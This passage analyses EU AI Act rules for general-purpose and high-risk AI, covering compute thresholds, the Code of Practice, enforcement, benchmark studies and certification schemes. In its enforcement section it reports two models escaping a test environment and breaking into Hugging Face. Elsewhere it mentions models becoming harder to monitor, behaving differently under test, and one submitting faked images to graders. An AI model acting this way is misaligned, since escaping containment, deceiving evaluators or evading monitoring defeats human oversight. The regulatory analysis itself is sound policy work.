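Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. Meta trained Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. The larger Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and is above it.

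Training computation is a practical measure because a developer knows it before training ends and nobody has to agree on a test first. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. When legislators settled on 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, the threshold covered only a few models, such as GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated used about 2 × 10²⁵.

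However, the law is concerned with what a model can do, and training computation measures that only indirectly. Suppose a better training method halves the computation needed for the same capabilities. A model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations now takes 8 × 10²⁴ and falls below the threshold for the presumption, although it is just as capable. Letting a model reason for longer when people use it also makes it more capable without adding to the training total.

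The threshold can also cover too many models, because as training budgets grow, models that are no longer among the best will cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

The Act allows for the threshold to be wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, based on factors such as benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can also change the figure without a new law, but its guidelines of July 2025 kept 10²⁵. The threshold is defensible as a trigger for closer examination, since a model that crosses it can stay on the market. It would be a poor measure of risk, because computation is only an indicator of capability, and capability is only one part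 of risk.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 mentions standardised protocols, but there is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet. Until one exists, providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

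That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that providers must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model
- harmful manipulation of people

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Bisconti and Galisai, describes the Code's approach as a continuous cycle in which providers identify risks, assess and reduce them, monitor the model after release and report incidents. The Code also separates a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a computer but never try to, so an evaluator learns little about its propensities by testing its capabilities. A third factor is the model's affordances, or what its setting allows it to do. The same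 model is more dangerous with internet access than without it.

Benchmarks are one of several evaluation methods in the Code. Others include simulations, red-teaming (in which experts attack the model), and experiments that compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, since a model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one. Results should be reproducible and hold outside the test. In most cases independent evaluators must also examine the model, and the provider reports the results to the AI Office.

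The Code calls for much better evidence than ALTAI did but, like the draft standards for high-risk systems, lets each provider set the pass mark. Each provider defines its own risk tiers, such as one for models that would substantially help a beginner make a pathogen, and decides which risks to accept.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

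The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than thirty providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

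The safety questions became urgent in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

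In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A developer could not answer any of these questions with a benchmark score.

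So far, enforcement has mainly produced questions. In an open letter in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including how much computation a developer used and what its evaluations found.

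Under draft rules from October 2026, any of six investigative steps would restart the AI Office's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026).

### COMPL-AI: turning articles into tests

Researchers started turning the Act into tests before the Code existed. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive attempt for language models. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the project as a first step, though Guldimann and colleagues stress that their results have no legal force.

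They began with the principles in the Act's preamble, which come from the seven requirements of 2019, and collected the articles relevant to each principle. They left out accountability because the Act mentions it without defining it. Next they translated the articles into technical requirements and looked for an existing benchmark for each. If nothing suitable existed, they wrote a test or recorded the gap.

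| Legal requirement | COMPL-AI's test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | Whether misspellings, dialect or paraphrasing reduce the score on a knowledge test | Disturbances in a particular use |
| Output that deployers can interpret (Article 13) | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Why it gave an answer |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 74 scenarios in which the model has to deny being human | What the finished product tells its users |
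| A policy to comply with copyright law (Article 53) | Whether the model reproduces passages from copyrighted books, using 1,000 samples | The policy |
| Documenting discriminatory impacts (Annex IV) | Whether a person's sex changes the model's judgement of their income | The effects of real decisions |

Each test is reasonable but covers less than the requirement it is paired with. The copyright test is the clearest example, because the Act requires a copyright policy and a developer could pass the test without having one.

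Several requirements had no test. Guldimann and colleagues found that the principle of human agency and oversight concerns the whole system and the organisation around it, so it sets no technical requirement for the model alone. They knew of no adequate tool for measuring how well a language model's output can be explained. They also couldn't test "corrigibility", for which they found no clear technical definition. They derived it from a passage in Article 7 of the Act about whether people can correct or reverse the outcome of using a system, which depends on much more than the model. They had tests for training data, but developers had not released the data.

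Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and converted every result to a score between 0 and 1. Overall scores ranged from 0.72, for Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B, to 0.84, for GPT-4 Turbo. Smaller models were often weak on robustness and safety.

Two requirements did not distinguish between the models. Every model scored 0 on traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark to identify its text. Every model scored 1 on protecting users' privacy, but Guldimann and colleagues explain that the available benchmarks couldn't detect memorised personal data in any model. The perfect score therefore showed only that the test had found nothing, though a compliance officer who saw it without this explanation would probably take it as proof of privacy.

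The overall score is the average of the scores for five principles. Every model scored at least 0.96 on two of them, privacy and societal well-being, which raises the overall scores. Without those two, GPT-4 Turbo falls from 0.84 to 0.74, and Mistral-7B from 0.72 to 0.55. Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 for robustness and safety, which is not apparent from its overall score of 0.72.

The Act does not rank its requirements. This is a reason to report the results for each one separately, since a provider can't make up for failing one requirement by doing well on another. Guldimann and colleagues instead use it to defend the simple average.

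### Bench-2-CoP: what the questions cover

A year after COMPL-AI looked for benchmarks to match the law, Prandi and colleagues asked how much of the Code of Practice existing benchmarks cover. They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for benchmarks the companies used, selected five, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total.

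The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that matter for systemic risk. Experts sorted a sample of 597 questions into these categories by hand, and three language models then sorted the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Prandi and colleagues therefore used it to sort the remaining questions.

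They then decided which categories contribute to each of the Code's four risks. The last column of this table shows how many questions concern the most relevant capability itself:

| Risk | Related questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
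| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The 88% for manipulation is much less reassuring than it looks. Most of it comes from questions that Gemini classified as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false statements as fact. Most of those questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. A wrong answer on MMLU counts as a hallucination, even though getting a chemistry question wrong doesn't involve manipulating anyone.

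The 844 questions on loss of control are similar. Of these, 813 are about "misalignment" with human values, and they mostly test whether a model knows the ethical theories covered in philosophy exams. A model that answers all of them correctly could still hack into a company such as Hugging Face.

The study's count of 115,700 MMLU questions matches the entire downloadable dataset, but the test itself has only 14,042. Another 99,842 are auxiliary training questions from other sources. The study's percentages therefore describe a dataset more than the tests on which developers report scores.

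The check on Gemini's sorting is also weakest for the rarest categories. Only 31 of the nearly 195,000 questions were about cyber, so the sample of 597 probably contained none of them. The high kappa is therefore very little evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although writing code is a large part of automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as METR. The finding of zero coverage therefore applies only to six popular benchmarks and does not show that nobody tests for loss of control.

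The result is convincing within those limits. Even if Gemini had missed nine out of ten cyber questions, the benchmarks would contain only about 310 of them, or 0.16% of the total. A developer who submitted scores on these six benchmarks would have told the AI Office almost nothing about three of the four risks. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own" and that regulators should ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that also includes red-teaming and monitoring in use.

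### What a score measures

The Commission's own scientists also have doubts about whether benchmark scores are good measures of the properties they are named after. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. The problems it identifies include biased datasets, poor documentation and a failure to separate real differences from noise. It also criticises testing a model once, by itself and mostly on text, when people use it over time and together with other systems. Commercial competition makes this worse because it rewards high scores, even those developers get by gaming the test.

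Test questions often end up on the internet, and so in training data, which means a model can get a high score partly by remembering them, without becoming more capable. Prandi and colleagues cite a study in which many leading models showed signs of having memorised questions from two popular mathematics benchmarks.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) focused on construct validity. Experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences, each presenting a benchmark for language models. Only about half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

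Suppose one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 84%. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 7.5 points, so the four-point lead could easily be due to chance. Without that margin, a buyer or an authority would conclude that the second model is better.

In a checklist, Bean and colleagues also ask benchmark designers to define the property they want to measure, make sure that the tasks measure it and little else, and justify the link between the tasks and the property. This resembles the explanation that Annex IV requires from providers of high-risk systems. The checklist may improve new benchmarks, but it can't repair the old ones that developers still cite. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to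 judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

An additional problem is that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing*. They gave dozens of models a capability score, using the statistical factor that best explained the models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then measured how closely safety benchmark results correlated with it. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

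Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such a rise as progress in safety. A developer that trains a larger model will probably get a better TruthfulQA score without doing any work on honesty. The larger model may in fact repeat fewer misconceptions, but its score adds little to what the capability tests already showed and is no evidence that the developer's safety measures work.

The correlation was much weaker for some properties, including social bias and resistance to attacks designed to get around a model's safeguards. It was negative for dangerous knowledge, where more capable models did worse. Regulators should therefore prefer safety benchmarks on which a developer can't raise a model's score simply by making the model larger. BBQ, a bias benchmark that both COMPL-AI and *Bench-2-CoP* include, is a better candidate than TruthfulQA in this respect.

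Finally, models may behave differently when they are tested than when people actually use them.

### Top scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with real work more directly. It combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

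The next round included newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

A single organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and the models might do better on another's. But a top score on the index doesn't guarantee work of a professional standard. Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models for the test, and real tasks also require a model to find out what the client needs.

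Averaging benchmark scores hides differences between the benchmarks themselves. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one on software engineering.

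Replacing the compute threshold with a capability index would raise the same problem. Two models with the same index score could differ greatly in their ability to carry out a cyberattack, and developers would have a reason to keep their scores just below the limit. An index seems a more natural trigger for the duties in Article 55 than a count of operations, because it is closer to the law's purpose. But a developer can lower a test score without giving up any capability, whereas cutting computation usually makes the model worse.

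Realistic tasks are a better test, but they are expensive to grade. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, looked for a cheaper way to grade its Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. When AI systems did the reviewing instead, they overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model. The AI reviewers still ranked the systems in roughly the right order.

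That difference matters for regulation because an authority deciding whether a model is safe enough needs the absolute level to be right, while a buyer who only wants the better of two models can use a ranking.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Those who favour benchmarks can accept most of this criticism and still argue that the alternative is often worse. A developer's statement that it takes cybersecurity seriously is impossible to check, whereas anyone with access to the model can repeat a benchmark and compare the result with the published score. Guldimann and colleagues see COMPL-AI as proof that developers can have practical technical guidelines, and its gaps as a list of research still needed. The attempt to test privacy, for example, made more people aware that the available tests can't detect memorised data.

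This is a good argument for publishing scores along with the exact procedure. Doing so also addresses part of the open letter's complaint about self-declarations, because the AI Office can rerun a fixed test far more easily than it can review a developer's general judgement about risk. Benchmarks are most useful here for comparing a model with its earlier version. If an update makes a model twice as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, running the same test before and after the update will probably reveal the change, even if nobody knows the ideal score.

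In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that completes a realistic cyberattack in a test has shown that it can do so, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used poor prompts or too few tasks. Suppose a model gets all 31 of the cyber questions in *Bench-2-CoP* wrong. Statistically, its true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 9%, and an attacker can try many times. The result also wouldn't show whether the model could carry out other kinds of attack. The AI Office can therefore treat a high score as a reason to demand safeguards, but it shouldn't waive them because of a low one.

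The evidence doesn't support setting a single benchmark score above which a model counts as safe. Existing benchmarks leave out most of the risks in the Code, many partly measure general capability, and their average scores hide failures.

The hiring company should be just as careful with the benchmark scores of the language models it is considering. The scores can help it narrow the choice to three or four models, and a good result on BBQ would be a reason to prefer one of them. But BBQ consists of short questions about social stereotypes, and the company needs to know how its ranking software will treat a 55-year-old's application. To find that out, it has to build the software and test it on applications.

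## 2020 to 2026: labels and certificates as evidence of safety

Once the hiring-software company has tested its product, it has to tell employers and applicants the results. Few will read a technical file, so most will see only a mark, a certificate or a label. These can look equally official, but some certify a company's procedures, some certify a tested property of the product, and some are based only on the provider's own declaration.

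### Who does the checking behind a CE mark

A provider can put the CE mark on a high-risk system only after a conformity assessment. Bisconti and Galisai note that the routes in EU product law range from internal control, where a company checks its own work, to full quality assurance with an outside body. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which route applies:

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
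|---|---|
| Listed uses in hiring, education, critical infrastructure, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| Listed uses in biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws name, which for most medical software is a notified body |

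A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Commission has so far cited only EN 18286, the quality management standard, so a provider of face recognition software could not yet rely on standards alone and would need a notified body.

Under internal control, the hiring company can assess its own software without a notified body. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance, and that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The mark includes no accuracy figures, so software that is right about 79% of older applicants can carry the same mark as software that is right about 94%. If a notified body was involved in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE", though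 few job applicants will know to look for it.

The declaration has some value as evidence, because the company knows its software best and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules. But the company also wants to sell its software, which gives it a reason to interpret its own test results favourably. How much a buyer can infer from the mark therefore depends largely on how often authorities check.

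### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A company can also pay a certification body of its choice to certify its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission found unsuitable for Article 17. ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone. The certification body's auditors check whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard also lists 38 controls, and a company can leave some out if it justifies doing so. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves, and ETUC listed it as published in November 2025.

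The certificate is evidence about the company's procedures. One certified company could sell ranking software that is right about 79% of older applicants while another sells software that is right about 93%, because the auditors check that each company reviews its results, not that the results are good. A company with working procedures is probably more likely to notice and address the lower accuracy, but a buyer can't work out an error rate from the certificate. Buyers should also read the certificate's scope, because a company can certify one department and leave out the one that develops the hiring software.

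A company pays the certification body that audits it, and can hire a different one next time if it is dissatisfied. This gives auditors a reason not to be much stricter than their competitors, although it doesn't make their audits dishonest.

### Trust labels

Trust labels are meant for people who won't read an audit report. VDE's label, with grades from A to G, was the first detailed design, and many others followed. *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), from the EU-funded project Adra-e, reviews them. The University of Galway wrote it, and Adra-e reformatted it for public release in April 2025. The report found five labels and eleven certificates, as well as various quality marks, seals and codes of conduct. It also reports that fourteen member states, including France, Ireland and the Netherlands, had pushed for more self-certification.

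Adra-e shortlisted eleven schemes that were supposed to be "developed and in use", but one was a mandatory label that a German commission had only recommended, and another was a British fairness certificate whose criteria each industry had yet to define. The schemes also certify different things. The Open Ethics label lets developers disclose information about their own products, whereas the Fraunhofer Institute's certificate is meant to signal technical reliability and responsible use. Adra-e's review compares the schemes by how well they cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and similar rules elsewhere. This helps people choose a label, but a scheme could cover all seven articles and still label bad software.

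ISO and IEC also have a project on "trustworthiness fact labels", ISO/IEC 42117. The title suggests something like the nutrition table on food packaging. In November 2025 ETUC still listed it as a preliminary project, the stage before formal drafting, so companies could not yet certify anything against it.

Hallensleben (2026) makes the most specific recent proposal in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, a talk in Nicosia. He wants each standard to describe the quality of AI for one group of uses, such as detecting financial fraud or deepfakes. Each would have about two dozen indicators and a handful of quality levels, with automated technical tests behind most of them "rather than reams of documentation". This would certify tested properties, which VDE's reliability grades mostly do not. He treats legal compliance as the baseline every product should meet.

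Hallensleben has a commercial interest in this proposal, though that does not make it wrong. He chairs JTC 21 but is also Chief Trust Officer of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, and a market that demands automated tests would bring business to companies that run them. He lists both positions on his title slide, and the slides that describe the indicators come from Resaro's company deck.

| What the buyer sees | What it certifies | Who gains from it |
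|---|---|---|
| CE mark on hiring software | The provider's own declaration | The provider |
| CE mark with a notified body's number | The notified body's assessment, often of procedures and documents | The provider, and the body it pays |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's procedures | The company, and the auditor it pays |
| Open Ethics label | What the developer discloses | The developer |
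| Hallensleben's quality levels | Mostly tested properties, for one group of uses | Vendors with good results, and testing companies |

### TRUSTe and the websites that bought its seal

Something similar happened with websites in the late 1990s, when TRUSTe began selling them privacy seals to display to visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it. For about half a million of the most popular websites, the paper compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a fresh email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

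| | With TRUSTe's seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. He attributes the difference to adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements, so a bad site could get the seal easily and had a strong reason to want it. TRUSTe also charged its members up to $7,999 a year.

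TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, and that one of the bad sites Edelman named had appeared on its list by mistake. The privacy objection is reasonable, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so a site could send far too much and still keep its promises. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of a decent business. List errors are unlikely to explain the result, because 28 of the 50 bad sites would have to be listed by mistake to bring the rate down to that of other sites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

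The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case.

BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (1%) were untrustworthy, though the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, which caused a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

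The TRUSTe result applies most directly to voluntary AI labels that rely on self-assessment and charge the companies they certify. It applies less to ISO/IEC 42001, where auditors examine records, and least to the CE mark, because the law requires good and bad providers alike to use it. The figures don't cover AI, but researchers could apply the same method by running labelled and unlabelled hiring programs on the same set of applications.

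### PIP and the auditor who checked the procedures

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. Many contained industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone PIP had declared. The implants carried the CE mark, and a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach.

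National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes TÜV's job as auditing the quality management system, examining the product's design and keeping the company under surveillance. A design file can be correct even if the factory uses a different gel. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

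French courts then disagreed about whether TÜV had had such evidence. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The court ordered TÜV to compensate more than 13,000 women. In May 2023 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, quashed this and other appeal judgments in whole or in part, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, in which the company blames PIP's fraud. But in a ruling of the same date, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation held that a notified body that sees signs of non-compliance must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced. In 2024 it accepted that the certifier could be liable for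 not making such inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

The PIP case shows that an auditor can visit 13 times and miss a defect in the product. It does not show how often certified AI will fail, because PIP deceived its auditor deliberately and most faults in AI systems are probably accidental. The software equivalent of the wrong gel would be a provider having the version in the file assessed and then selling a different one, perhaps after a routine update that nobody thought important.

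The AI Act gives notified bodies stronger powers than TÜV had to use. They can examine training and test data, and must run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them. However, no notified body will assess hiring software.

### New York's mandatory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under US guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

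For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as if they were looking for a job. They found audits from 18 employers, the required notices to applicants from 13, and both from only 11.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

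Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told the same research group in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer has a good reason to withhold an audit, because a low ratio can help an applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

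For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one audit can report dozens of ratios.

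The audits also had gaps. In 83% of them, the auditors did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, *k* of those were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*k* / (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the software shortlists 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 are women and none were shortlisted, the rate for women is 30% and the ratio is 0.6. If all 50 are women and all were shortlisted, the ratio is about 1.27. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the applicants with missing data won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled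 the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits hardly tested the software. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores are not evidence of how the software performs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave most of these choices to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

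This evidence is the closest to the hiring company's situation, but the AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. It regulates providers as well as employers, creates a public EU database of high-risk systems, and gives providers less room to opt out. Under Article 6, a provider can argue that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, as ranking software does, can't use this exemption. Like New York's law, however, the Act sets no pass mark for bias, and New York at least requires employers to publish their ratios. European providers will also often lack data on applicants' ethnicity.

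### When a number counts as evidence

A number is evidence of safety only if somebody has stated a claim, explained how the measure relates to harm, and run a test that the system could have failed. All three cases fell short of this standard. TRUSTe's seal stood for a narrower claim than visitors assumed. At PIP, good procedures were not reliable evidence about the gel in the implants. The auditor who used random scores ran a test unrelated to the software, so no bias in the software could have made it fail the test.

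The hiring company's 91% has the same problem until the company says what the figure is meant to prove. The claim could be that the software rejects at most 10% of suitable office-job applicants over the age of 50. The link to harm is that those it rejects lose an interview they should have had. To test the claim, independent panels could identify 500 such applicants before the software screens them, and the software would fail if it rejected more than 50 of them.

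Edelman's analysis shows why the possibility of failure matters. A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products get it more often than bad ones:

P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad)

Suppose 80% of ranking programs treat older applicants fairly, and 95% of the fair ones pass a test. If the unfair programs pass just as often, a buyer who sees a pass should still be 80% confident that the program is fair. If 80% of the unfair programs pass, the buyer's confidence should rise to 83%, and if only 20% of them pass, it should rise to 95%.

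One objection to this standard is that it is too strict, since some harms are so rare that no affordable test would reveal them. Good procedures may then be the best evidence available, which is a reason to combine several kinds of evidence. But a company that relies on procedures should still explain why they would prevent the harm.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides this into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have used these arguments, known as safety cases, for decades. Bisconti and Galisai recommend them for AI because engineers usually can't explain a model's inner workings well enough to prove it is safe. In their scheme, the provider also states the remaining risk and updates the case when it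 retrains the model or the conditions of use change.

The hiring company's main claim might be that its software does not put older applicants at a serious disadvantage. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- The software rejects at most 10% of suitable older applicants, as the test with independent panels showed.
- Recruiters notice most of the remaining errors, as a test with planted errors showed.
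- Updates do not change either result, because the company repeats both tests before each release.

Metrics support the first two claims, and a procedure supports the last. An inspector who doubts the main claim can identify which part of the argument to challenge, and this is impossible with a single score or a CE mark.

The format has serious weaknesses. Doubts add up, so if the company is 90% sure of each of the three smaller claims and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 73% sure that all three hold. An argument can also look complete when it is not. If nobody thought of applicants with foreign degrees, nothing in the case will show the omission. The company also writes the case to reach a conclusion it already favours. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that this encourages people to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

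The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died, although BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed key dangers. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

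Bisconti and Galisai propose that teams independent of the developers attack the system, and that providers publish a list of the functions and interactions that nobody has tested yet. They also want standard templates so that assessors can follow and challenge the reasoning, though they expect these to take time and repeated trials across many products. However, a company can fill in a template without thinking, much as it could with ALTAI.

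### What labels could still do for buyers

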